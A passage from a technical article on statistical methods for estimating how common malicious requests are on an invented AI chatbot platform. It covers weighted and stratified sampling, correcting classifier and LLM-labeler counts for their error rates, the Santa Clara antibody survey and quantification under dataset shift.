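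Liu cites advice to use no more than six or seven strata, or at most five to ten, and warns against strata too thin to contain any positives. Coarse strata are also more practical because fewer items change stratum when engineers retrain the classifier.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Sampling strata at different rates distorts the raw sample. The platform's reviewers would find about 234 malicious conversations among the 820 flagged ones and about two among the 9,180 others, so 2.4% of the sample would be malicious, 24 times the true prevalence. To undo the distortion, the platform weights each labeled conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator does this for any set of selection chances. If conversation i has probability q_i of entering the sample, and Y_i is 1 if it is malicious and 0 if not, then:

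estimated malicious total = Σ Y_i / q_i, summed over the sample

This works because a malicious conversation enters the sample with probability q_i and contributes 1/q_i when it does, so its average contribution over many samples is exactly 1. On the platform, a flagged conversation has a 2.9% chance of selection and counts as 34, while an unflagged one has a 0.092% chance and counts as 1,086. The 234 flagged and two unflagged malicious conversations found in the sample therefore give an estimated total of about 10,160.

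The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is for sampling with replacement, where the same item can be drawn more than once. If each of n draws picks item i with probability p_i, the estimate is (1/n) Σ Y_i/p_i, and an item drawn twice counts twice. When the sample is a tiny fraction of the traffic, sampling with and without replacement give nearly the same estimate.

Neither method requires a good classifier. A score that ranks conversations badly will waste labels and widen the interval, but it won't bias the estimate if the company knows every selection probability and none of them is zero. Ordinary review queues fail this condition because platforms often send only the highest-scoring items to reviewers, as Leipus (2026) explains in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*. Items below the cutoff have no chance of selection, so weighting can't correct for their absence.

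A company can also create this problem by accident if it uses last month's labels to decide where to sample this month. If a low-scoring band produced no positives last month, a naive rule would set its sampling rate to zero, and nobody would look there again. Liu's remedy is to draw between 10% and 50% of the sample from the ordinary distribution of traffic and the rest according to the score. This keeps every item eligible and limits how large any weight can get. If 20% of the sample comes from the ordinary distribution, no item can count for more than five times what it would in a simple random sample. Liu reports that weighting by score and then grouping by score more than tripled the number of positives in YouTube's samples and cut the width of the interval by over 30%.

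Unfinished reviews can distort the weights as well. If reviewers take longer to confirm violations than to clear harmless videos, an estimate made before they finish will be too low. Liu advises waiting until few labels are missing and dividing by the number of reviews completed in each stratum, not the number planned.

### Pinterest's daily system

Dobi and colleagues describe a system that has applied these ideas at Pinterest every day for over a year. Each item that users viewed that day gets a sampling weight:

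weight = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the item's number of views, and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the chance of selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1 in production. The small constant ε keeps even the lowest-scoring items eligible. New items without a score get a substitute score, such as the day's median. An item's chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the total weight. If two items have the same number of views, one with a score of 0.5 is therefore about 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0.005.

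To draw the sample in a single pass through the logs, the system generates a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −log(U)/weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. A language model then labels them. To estimate prevalence, the system divides the weighted views of violating items by the weighted views of all sampled items. An item's weighted views are C/p, where C is its number of views and p is its chance of being selected on a draw. With Pinterest's settings, views largely cancel out of C/p, so an item counts roughly in inverse proportion to its risk score. Because the system never uses the risk score as a label, Pinterest can change its enforcement thresholds without changing what it measures.

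Across three policy areas, sampling by both views and risk score made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as sampling by views alone. But relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violating, and drew 10,000 labels with different values of γ. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. The sample had so few low-scoring items, each with such a large weight, that a handful of them determined the result.

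To detect this, Pinterest monitors the *effective sample size*, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is an item's weighted views. For 1,000 items with equal weights, it equals 1,000. If one item has half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, it drops to about 4. In the simulation with γ = 4, the effective sample size was about 1% of the number of labels.

Effective sample size reflects the precision lost to unequal weights, though, but not the precision gained by finding more malicious conversations. The invented platform's stratified sample has an effective size of about 9,200, slightly less than the 10,000 of a simple random sample, even though its standard error is half as large. Dobi and colleagues saw something similar when they made the simulated risk score less accurate. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average and the effective sample size barely changed, but the interval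 widened by up to 63% because fewer violating items entered the sample. Pinterest therefore also monitors the number of positives.

The language model makes daily measurement affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that it costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about 15 times as fast. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day per policy, Pinterest can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. The model still makes mistakes, which need a separate correction, and people check a random subset of each day's sample, drawn by the same sampling design. Dobi and colleagues also report that day-to-day movements in many policy areas come less from sampling error than from ambiguous policy decisions and changes in what people post, neither of which more labels would fix.

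Pinterest also uses these labels to estimate prevalence in about 100 product experiments at a time. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which divides the risk scores into bands, estimates the prevalence in each band from the daily sample, and applies those rates to each experiment's traffic. A chatbot company could compare countries or products in the same way, without labeling each one separately. The method assumes that the prevalence in each band is the same everywhere. In one experiment that removed high-scoring content, it showed a 27% fall in prevalence, while direct labeling showed a 19% fall.

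For conversations, the weight depends only on risk, not on view counts. The rest of Pinterest's design would work for a chatbot with little change if the company has logs it can sample and people allowed to check the labels.

### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

So far the classifier has only helped to choose which conversations people read. *Prediction-powered inference* also uses machine labels in the estimate itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average machine label across a large body of data, then correct it with the average error in a small random sample that people have labeled:

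estimated prevalence = average machine label − average of (machine label − human label)

On the platform, the classifier flags 0.28% of all traffic. Among 10,000 random conversations with human labels, it would wrongly flag about 20 and miss about two, so it overcounts by 18 in 10,000, or 0.18 percentage points. Subtracting this from 0.28% gives an estimated prevalence of 0.10%. The estimate is unbiased however poor the classifier is, as long as the human labels are right and the sample is random. Survey statisticians have long called this method the difference estimator.

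The estimate is unbiased, but it is noisier than one that ignores the classifier, because it now depends on 22 classifier errors instead of 10 malicious conversations. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness in the original method and fixes it by giving the machine labels a tunable weight λ, so that poor predictions count for less. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. The best λ for the platform is about 0.29, which matches the classifier's precision, so each flag counts as 0.29 of a malicious conversation.

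| Use of 10,000 human labels | Standard error, as a share of the malicious total |
|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 32% |
| Random sample plus classifier flags, full weight | 47% |
| Random sample plus classifier flags, λ = 0.29 | 28% |
| Stratified sample with Neyman allocation | 15% |

With this classifier, choosing better conversations to read helps far more than adding its flags to the estimate. A more accurate machine labeler would change the comparison. Suppose a language model catches 95% of malicious conversations and wrongly marks only 0.01% of benign ones. If it labels a random 1,000,000 conversations and people label 10,000, the standard error is about 13%. But the human sample would contain only one or two of the model's errors, so the correction would vary as much from sample to sample as the count of missed conversations did before.

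A company can combine both ideas by sending human reviewers the conversations on which the machine is least certain, then weighting each label by the inverse of its conversation's selection probability. glide-py's *Cost and uncertainty scores available*, a tutorial for a statistics library, simulates this for an AI assistant that makes things up in 10% of conversations. An automated judge costs $0.05 per conversation and a person costs $10. With $6,000, the company could buy either 600 human labels or 565 human labels and 6,857 machine labels, which together are as informative as 940 human ones. The saving is useful but much smaller than the 200-fold difference in price might suggest, and made-up answers in the simulation are 100 times as common as malicious conversations on the platform.

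For cases where human labels are very scarce, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes modeling the judge's error rates directly and restricting them to a plausible range. This makes the estimate less variable but slightly biased. A wrong range would presumably distort the estimate more when the behavior is rare, because even a tiny false positive rate can then produce most of the flagged requests.

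### Estimating the detection rate

Sampling unflagged traffic also lets the company estimate its detection rate. Wei and colleagues study this for social media, where EU law requires platforms to report on the accuracy of automated moderation. They simulated a filter that used a list of ten keywords on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments, although its overall accuracy was nearly 95%.

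Among the comments that passed the filter, 4.1% were toxic. Estimating this share to within 20% took 2,247 labels with simple random sampling. Wei and colleagues also used a language model's scores to divide the comments into eight equal groups and labeled 50 from each as a pilot. They used the pilot to approximate Neyman allocation, since a company can't calculate σ_h before it has labeled anything. This method took about 940 labels. It would have taken 353 with perfect advance knowledge of where to draw the boundaries and how to allocate the labels. They also add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each group, so that a group with no toxic comments in the pilot still gets labels.

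They then applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit communities, using data from December 2022. In r/politics, 7% of visible comments were personal attacks and moderators had removed 0.77% of comments, which puts the detection rate at about 10%. In r/legaladvice, the figures were 1.5% and 7.65%, for a detection rate of 84%. Both rates are upper limits, because the calculation treats every removed comment as a personal attack. Moderators in r/legaladvice remove many comments for being off topic, so the true rate there may be far lower. Stratified sampling would reduce the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, depending on the community.

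The published confidence intervals for Reddit look too narrow. Wei and colleagues give the prevalence in r/legaladvice as 1.25% to 1.75%, but this comes from 400 labels, only six of which (1.5%) are personal attacks. Their own variance formula gives an interval of at least 0.4% to 2.6%, which would put the detection rate between about 74% and 95%. The contrast with r/politics is still clear with the wider interval, but the claim that a few hundred labels can measure a detection rate to within two or three percentage points is not supported.

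Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. In an *elusion test*, they read a random sample of the documents their search discarded. In the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, one side found two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397, a rate of 0.08%. This implies about 490 relevant documents in the discarded pile of 590,706, with a 95% interval from roughly 60 to 1,800. The court's special master observed that a low rate can be misleading when the pile is large and relevant documents are rare, and ordered a further search. An earlier extra search of the same pile had found 28 relevant documents.

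Sampling only the discarded pile also misses reviewers' errors, as ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates with an invented case. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, while software excludes another 4,000,000 that nobody reads. A sample of the excluded documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, so the search seems to have found 76% of the relevant material. But on a second look, 10% of the documents marked relevant are not, and 40% of those marked irrelevant are. On those counts, the search found 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, or 37%. An AI company should therefore also sample conversations that its classifier flagged and a reviewer then cleared, which are the equivalent of the documents marked irrelevant.

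An order of the United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) required such a check. Where software had excluded documents, the lawyers had to sample 500 that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had read. An expert then labeled all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) likewise stresses that the new labels must be independent of the original review. A reviewer who knows that the classifier passed a conversation may be more inclined to pass it too, which would make the classifier look better than it is.

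The court order describes an estimated detection rate of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but adequacy under the order also depends on whether the missed documents are important or just duplicates. The same distinction applies to missed conversations, since missing ten failed attempts to write a phishing email is less serious than missing one working recipe for a nerve agent.

### The privacy cost

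To find about two missed conversations, the platform's reviewers have to read nearly 9,180 private ones that raised no suspicion. Some will contain medical problems, legal trouble, or things the user has told no one else. The privacy problem is milder for social media companies because much of what they sample is already public. Even so, Wei and colleagues treated their published Reddit data as including personal data under EU law and relied on that law's provisions for scientific research.

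Reading fewer conversations protects privacy but makes the estimate less precise. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged conversations and found nothing malicious, there could still be up to about 30,000 misses by the rule of three. Asking users for permission would be more respectful, but it would bias the sample, since people with malicious requests could refuse.

Machine labeling is a better compromise. At Pinterest, a language model does most of the labeling and trained staff check a small part, so they see less disturbing material. The labeler receives the content and its metadata but not the users' identities, and Pinterest restricts access to the samples and limits how long it keeps them. A chatbot company could do the same, though conversations often reveal who wrote them. People would still have to read some conversations that the model marked benign to find out what it misses.

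Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement and takes no action against the users or content in the sample. If a chatbot company promised to do the same, users might more easily accept having their conversations read at random, but the promise would be hard to keep if a reviewer found a credible plan to kill someone.

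## Correcting a classifier's count for its error rates

The platform's classifier has already marked all 10,000,000 conversations, so the company could skip the sampling and count the flags, a method researchers call *classify and count*. This gives a prevalence of 0.28%, nearly three times the true 0.1%, because the classifier adds 19,980 false flags and misses only 2,000 malicious conversations. A platform with a billion conversations would also get 0.28%, because more traffic narrows the interval but doesn't correct the estimate.

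A flag count is correct only when false positives and misses are equal in number. With a detection rate d and a false positive rate f, this happens at a prevalence of f/(f + 1 − d), which is about 1% for the invented platform's classifier. The count is too high below that prevalence and too low above it. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on skills for AI agents, the classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills, and correcting for its errors raised the estimate only to 26.5%. The correction was small mainly because that classifier's false positives and misses cancel at a prevalence of about 25%. The paper attributes the small correction to a low false positive rate, but the rate was 5.8%, 29 times the invented platform's.

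### Deriving the correction

Write p for the flag rate and π for prevalence, as before. Malicious conversations contribute πd to the flag rate and benign ones contribute (1 − π)f, so:

p = πd + (1 − π)f = f + π(d − f)

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (p − f) / (d − f)

If all 10,000,000 conversations were benign, the classifier would flag 20,000 of them. It flags 27,980, which is 7,980 more. Replacing a benign conversation with a malicious one adds 0.798 flags on average (0.8 − 0.002), so it takes 10,000 malicious conversations to produce the extra 7,980 flags.

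Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. Machine learning researchers call it *adjusted classify and count*, and Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, traces it to 1966. The formula needs no labels on the conversations being counted, but it does need values of d and f that are accurate for live traffic.

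### Sensitivity to the false positive rate

Here is what happens to the platform's estimate when the company gets one of the error rates wrong:

| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed detection rate | Estimated prevalence | Estimated malicious total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 80% | 0.125% | 12,500 |
| 0.20% (true) | 80% (true) | 0.100% | 10,000 |
| 0.22% | 80% | 0.075% | 7,500 |
| 0.28% | 80% | about zero | about zero |
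| 0.20% | 90% | 0.089% | 8,900 |

An error of a tenth in the false positive rate changes the estimate by a quarter. The difference between 0.20% and 0.22% is only two extra false flags in every 10,000 benign conversations, but the platform has nearly ten million benign conversations. An error in the detection rate affects only the 10,000 malicious ones, so overstating that rate by ten percentage points lowers the estimate by just 11%. (A huge error would still matter. If the classifier really caught 8% of malicious conversations, the same flag rate would imply a prevalence of about 1%.)

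To measure f, the company can have reviewers identify m benign conversations and see how many of them the classifier flagged. The standard error is √(f(1 − f)/m). For a 95% interval that extends a tenth of f in each direction, 1.96 standard errors must equal 0.1f, which gives:

m = 1.96² × (1 − f) / (0.01 × f)

If f is 0.2%, this is about 190,000 benign labels, or more than 9,500 hours of reading at three minutes each. The prevalence estimate would still be uncertain by about 25% either way.

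If those labels came from a random sample of live traffic, the company would do better to ignore the classifier and count the malicious conversations directly. A sample that size would contain about 190 of them, enough to estimate the prevalence to within about 14%. The correction saves work only if benign labels are easy to get, or if the company can measure the error rates once and reuse them for months. Reuse is the usual reason for choosing this method, but it is risky because the error rates can change with the traffic.

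For any classifier that does better than chance, the flag rate alone gives an upper limit on f, the false positive rate, because malicious items only add to the flag rate. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* used this fact in Slovakia's mass testing program. It treated every positive result as false, calculated the rate of positive results in each of 79 counties, and took the lowest upper confidence limit as a ceiling on the test's false positive rate. On the platform, f can be at most 0.28%, so if the detection rate is 80%, prevalence must be between zero and 0.35%. The company could look for a tighter limit in a part of its traffic with few flags, such as recipe requests, but that limit might not apply to customers who often discuss computer security.

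### Pinterest's rule for applying the correction

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues analyze the same problem for the language model that labels the daily sample. The relative error in an uncorrected measurement is approximately:

f/π − (1 − d + f)

As violations become rarer, f/π grows without limit, while missed violations can lower the measurement by at most 100%. In the earlier example, where π and f are both 0.1% and about half of the measured positives are false, the measurement is 90% too high if the labeler catches 90% of violations. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimize false positives, as long as the detection rate stays acceptable. It also treats a sudden rise in measured prevalence as suspect, because labeling errors mostly raise the figure. Before accepting the rise, it labels the same items again and has policy experts check the positives that most influence the result.

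Pinterest doesn't always apply the correction, because subtracting an uncertain f can add more error from noise than it removes from bias. It reports the uncorrected figure by default and switches to the corrected one when f is more than about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between machine and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is supposed to detect.

On the invented platform, f is 71% of the flag rate, so the count needs correcting. Under Pinterest's rule of thumb, an uncorrected count would be acceptable only if the classifier flagged at most about one in 11,000 benign conversations, instead of one in 500.

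Dobi and colleagues also warn against measuring error rates on a convenient set of examples. If the labeler makes more mistakes on risky or widely viewed content, the error rates should be averages weighted by views. Pinterest therefore estimates them from the part of its daily sample that people check, using the same weights as the prevalence estimate. Similarly, a chatbot company would estimate them from a random subset of the conversations being counted, rather than from a collection of known jailbreaks and harmless questions.

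### Intervals and negative estimates

A confidence interval for the corrected prevalence has to include the uncertainty in all three inputs. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, from the job site's engineers, derives the usual approximation:

variance of π ≈ [variance of p + π² × variance of d + (1 − π)² × variance of f] / (d − f)²

Suppose the platform measured its detection rate on 1,000 malicious conversations and its false positive rate on 10,000 benign ones. As a share of the true prevalence, the standard error from the flag rate would be about 2%, from the detection rate also about 2%, and from the false positive rate 56%. The 95% interval for prevalence would run from slightly below zero to 0.21%. If the platform counted only the uncertainty in the flag rate, it would report 0.1% ± 0.004%, which would look very precise but leave out nearly all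 of the error.

The same formula gives the best way to divide a fixed number of labels, which for the platform is about 110 benign conversations for every malicious one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding the right division with a pilot, for example ten labels of each type. That could work when errors are common, but ten benign conversations would almost never include a false positive when the false-positive rate is one in 500. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. This is useful for grading a model's answers, but ten percentage points is a hundred times the platform's prevalence.

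The estimate can also be negative. This happens whenever the flag rate is below the assumed false positive rate, which can occur by chance alone. With 10,000 benign labels, the platform would get a negative estimate about 5% of the time, and with 2,000 labels about 21% of the time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on a scientific paper were similar, and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any measured rate below 3.2% becomes zero after correction. Readers could easily mistake such a zero for a finding that the behavior is absent, so reporting the upper end of the interval is more informative. A large negative estimate is worth investigating because it suggests that the classifier has a lower false positive rate on live traffic than it had in testing.

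With too few labels, the correction can be worse than no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 result by Greiner that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. On the platform, the correction beats the raw count only if the company has about 1,000 benign labels or more. Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J, which is d − f, because errors in the inputs grow in proportion to 1/J. This check is sensible but would miss the platform's problem, because the platform's classifier has a J of 0.80 and its estimate can still be negative. In Indeed's simulations, a classifier with the same J gave estimates close to the truth even with small validation samples, but the true prevalence there was 30%.

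Comparisons are riskier than single estimates. Fiedler compared two language models on biology questions, using other models as judges, and found that the judges' error rates differed a lot between the two. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates could make the better model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. A platform could make the same mistake when comparing products. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.10% for a general assistant and 0.08% for a coding assistant, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.20% of benign conversations on the first and 0.25% on the second. If the platform uses 0.20% for both, it will estimate 0.14% for the coding assistant and wrongly conclude that the coding assistant has more abuse.

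### The Santa Clara antibody survey

This problem caused a public dispute early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On April 3 and 4, 2020, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues tested 3,330 Santa Clara County residents, recruited through Facebook ads, for antibodies to the virus (*COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, 2020). Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive. After weighting the sample to match the county's population and correcting for test errors, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. That was 48,000 to 81,000 people, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, and implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of those it infected.

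Their main evidence on false positives came from 401 blood samples taken before the pandemic, two of which tested positive. That gives a false positive rate of 0.5%, which would make about 17 of the 50 positives false. But because this estimate was based on only two false positives, its 95% interval ran from about 0.1% to 1.7%, and a rate of 1.5% could account for all 50 positives.

Bendavid and colleagues warned that if the false positive rate were above 2.1%, their estimate would drop below 1% and the interval would include zero. That threshold was reassuringly high because they subtracted false positives after weighting the data, and weighting had nearly doubled the positive rate to 2.8%. In the unweighted data, a false positive rate of 1.5% was enough to explain every positive result, and their test data couldn't rule out a rate that high.

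Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, found that the survey team had misapplied the formula for combining the uncertainties. They reanalyzed the data with a Bayesian model, which gives more weight to combinations of prevalence, detection rate and false positive rate that better predict the survey and test results. The model only allows prevalences between 0% and 100%, so it can't produce a negative estimate. Their 95% interval for the share infected was 0% to 1.8%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) used a different approach and also found the survey inconclusive. Varying the detection rate between 80% and 95% made no difference to its result, but the false positive rate was crucial.

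The survey team then expanded its set of known negative samples to 3,324, according to *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020). The team's published paper, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), used the larger set to put the false positive rate between 0.3% and 0.8%. Its estimate of the share of residents who had been infected was 1.2% before weighting (0.7% to 1.8%) and 2.8% after (1.3% to 4.2%).

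The remaining disagreement was whether analysts could pool tests from different laboratories as if they all had the same error rates. Gelman and Carpenter thought they couldn't, so they let the rates vary between studies. Their interval then depended heavily on how much variation they allowed. With weak assumptions, it ran from 0% to 16%, because only three studies had measured the detection rate and they couldn't rule out a test that missed nearly every infection. With stronger assumptions, it narrowed to 0.1% to 2.1%. They concluded that the data were consistent with both the original claims and an infection rate near zero, although nobody believed the rate was zero.

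*Assessment of population infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Ontario, Canada* estimated that 0.5% of people had antibodies in the spring of 2020, assuming the test had no false positives. The estimate fell to 0.08% when the assumed false positive rate was 0.4% and the assumed detection rate was slightly higher.

Correcting the count is harder for the invented platform than for the Santa Clara survey. About a third of the survey's positives were probably false, compared with 71% of the platform's flags. Even the published study's interval for the false positive rate was half a percentage point wide, five times the platform's prevalence.

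### Bayesian methods for rare violations

Bayesian methods are also practical for routine monitoring. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook system for cases where as few as 1 in 100,000 items violate a policy. On many days, reviewers find no violations in the labeled sample. Ordinary bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the sample, then gives a prevalence of zero with no uncertainty.

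Their method divides items into five to ten buckets by classifier score and sets a prior distribution for the violation rate in each. It updates these priors with up to 30 days of labels, then averages the buckets' estimated rates, weighted by how much content each holds. For rare violations, the company reports the 97.5th percentile of the result to regulators as an upper limit. In effect, the method uses recent labels at each score level instead of a fixed d and f.

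The prior matters when the data are this sparse. With five buckets, the method's standard prior adds a fifth of an imaginary violation to each one. A bucket with 10,000 labels and no violations would get an average rate of about 2 in 100,000, which is higher than the true rate for the most rarely violated policies. This estimate is acceptable as a cautious upper limit but misleading as a best estimate.

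*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) also uses score bands, with a Bayesian model whose interval includes uncertainty from both the labeled examples and the new data. The method gives narrower intervals than earlier methods as the classifier improves. In Tasche's simulations, more accurate classifiers also shortened the intervals, and adjusted classify and count had the longest intervals of the methods compared. That method reduces each score to a yes-or-no flag, which discards information that could have made the estimate more precise.

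### Language models as labelers

When a company uses a language model to label conversations, the model is another classifier with its own d and f. Its count needs the same correction, even though its written explanations may sound careful. The correction can be large even for fairly common categories. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a model that found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 UK police incident logs. After human review of a subset and correction, the figure was 5.0%.

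The human labels used to measure those errors can be wrong too. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, used a model that labeled 23.3% of posts as educational. Correcting this figure against the agreed human labels gave 19.5%, while using one annotator's labels gave 12.7% and using the other's gave 24.0%. A confidence interval based on either annotator alone would not account for this disagreement, because the formula assumes the human labels are correct.

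Switching models can also change the count. Dobi and colleagues compared models with a single trained human reviewer on a test set for one Pinterest policy. GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting had a detection rate 8 percentage points lower than the reviewer's and a false positive rate 2.7 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate was 4 points higher than the reviewer's, and its false positive rate was 3.3 points higher. If a company switched from one model to the other without correcting for these differences, measured prevalence could jump even if the traffic stayed the same.

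These differences also show why test-set error rates can't go straight into the formula. If a false-positive rate was 2.7 points below the reviewer's, the reviewer's was at least 2.7%, which would mean about 270,000 false flags on the invented platform. The test set presumably contains many borderline items, and the same reviewer would make far fewer mistakes on ordinary content.

Asking several models, or the same model several times, doesn't remove the need for human labels. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that model answers can't determine prevalence without human labels or assumptions about the error rates. Such assumptions can provide upper and lower limits on it. Models and prompts plausibly share mistakes, so flags from three models on a novelist's question about poison are not three independent pieces of evidence.

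A labeler with a low detection rate causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that monitored a transaction agent and detected only about a fifth of the agent's failure patterns. It argues that if such a monitor reports no failures, no correction can recover the true rate without independent human data. This is right if the monitor never detects certain types of failure. But if it caught a random fifth of all failures, a large sample with no flags would still be good evidence that failures were rare.

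For very rare behavior, even checking the labeler's accuracy becomes impractical. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports production rates for GPT-5.4, including 63.4 harassment violations and 3.7 self-harm violations per 100,000 of the model's replies. These rates measure the model's misbehavior rather than malicious requests, but the measurement problem is the same. If a labeler wrongly marked one in 100,000 good replies as a self-harm violation, those errors would account for more than a quarter of the measured self-harm rate. Measuring a false positive rate that low to within a tenth of its value would take about 38 million human labels.

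The best remedy is to apply the correction only where malicious items are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to find pregnancies in police crash reports, warns that when prevalence is near one in a thousand, the corrected count "becomes meaningless" unless the labeler is almost perfect. The study therefore screened the reports first, corrected the model's count only among the reports that the screen flagged, and separately estimated how many pregnancies the screen had missed.

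The platform could do the same with its 27,980 flagged conversations, of which 29% are malicious. Suppose a language model catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly marks 1% of the benign ones as malicious. If the platform mistakenly used 2% instead of 1% in its correction, it would estimate 7,785 malicious conversations among the flags instead of 8,000, an error of less than 3%. The same mistake across all 10,000,000 conversations would give an estimated prevalence of about −1%. The platform would still need to sample the unflagged traffic to estimate how many malicious conversations the classifier missed.

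## Estimating prevalence when the traffic changes

A classifier's measured error rates go out of date. If the platform measures the detection rate in March and uses it to correct a count in June, the June estimate is right only if the classifier still catches the same share of malicious conversations. *Quantification* is the task of estimating the share of each class in a collection, without needing to classify every item correctly. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, credit Forman with naming the task in 2005. Researchers in this field mostly study collections that differ from their labeled data.

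Every method has to assume that something has stayed fixed since March, because March's labels would be useless if everything had changed. The main methods differ in what they assume stayed fixed.

### Label shift and covariate shift

Under *label shift*, prevalence changes, but malicious conversations look the same as before, and so do benign ones. Suppose a fraud gang opens thousands of accounts in June and sends the same kinds of requests that fraudsters sent in March. The detection rate and false positive rate stay at 80% and 0.2%, because they depend only on what each class looks like. But if the malicious total doubles to 20,000, the classifier flags 16,000 malicious conversations and 19,960 benign ones, so precision rises from 29% to 44%.

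Under *covariate shift*, the mix of conversations changes while the chance that a given kind of conversation is malicious stays the same. Suppose the news reports a serious flaw in popular server software, and three times as many people ask the platform about it. If 10% of these conversations were malicious before and 10% still are, this is covariate shift. It would not be covariate shift if all the extra questions came from a security firm protecting its clients, because the malicious share of these conversations would fall. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) gives an example from opinion research, in which the training data come from a different part of the population than the people whose opinions the researcher wants to estimate.

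Let X be the content of a conversation and Y its label. Label shift changes P(Y) but not P(X | Y), while covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y | X).

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, suggest asking whether the label or the content comes first. In product reviews, label shift is plausible if the label is the buyer's opinion, because the buyer forms that opinion before writing the review. Covariate shift is plausible if the label is whether other shoppers find the review helpful, because that depends on what the review says. By this reasoning, a platform should lean toward label shift if it defines malice by the sender's intent, and toward covariate shift if it judges only the text of the request.

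### Averaging calibrated probabilities

Many classifiers give each conversation a probability of being malicious. The probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, 30% of the conversations with a probability of 30% really are malicious. The average of calibrated probabilities across all the traffic is an estimate of prevalence, and researchers call this method *probabilistic classify and count*:

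estimated prevalence = (1/N) Σ s(x_i)

Here s(x_i) is the probability for conversation i. The platform's flag can serve as a crude probability with two values. In March, 28.6% of flagged conversations and 0.020% of unflagged ones were malicious, so the 27,980 flagged and 9,972,020 unflagged conversations included 10,000 malicious ones in total.

Suppose the classifier flags 35,960 of June's 10,000,000 conversations. With March's probabilities, the estimate is 12,280 malicious conversations, or 0.123%. This is correct if those probabilities still hold in June. But the classifier would also flag 35,960 conversations if the fraud gang were active, and then the true total would be 20,000. The method can work under covariate shift if the probabilities stay calibrated, but it fails under label shift because March's probabilities depend on March's prevalence.

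### The Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker iteration

In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a way to update the probabilities and the prevalence together. Their method, usually shortened to SLD, assumes label shift. Let π₀ be March's prevalence, q the current estimate for June, and s a conversation's probability under March's prevalence. Each round has two steps:

1. Update every probability: s′ = s(q/π₀) / [s(q/π₀) + (1 − s)(1 − q)/(1 − π₀)].
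2. Replace q with the average of the updated probabilities, then repeat until q stops changing.

The first step is Bayes' rule with a new base rate.

On the platform, q starts at March's 0.1%, so the first round leaves the probabilities alone and gives the same 0.123% as simple averaging. In the second round, q/π₀ is about 1.23, and the chance that a flagged conversation is malicious rises from 28.6% to 33.0%:

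| Round | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged | Estimated malicious total | New prevalence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 0.0201% | 10,282 + 1,998 = 12,280 | 0.123% |
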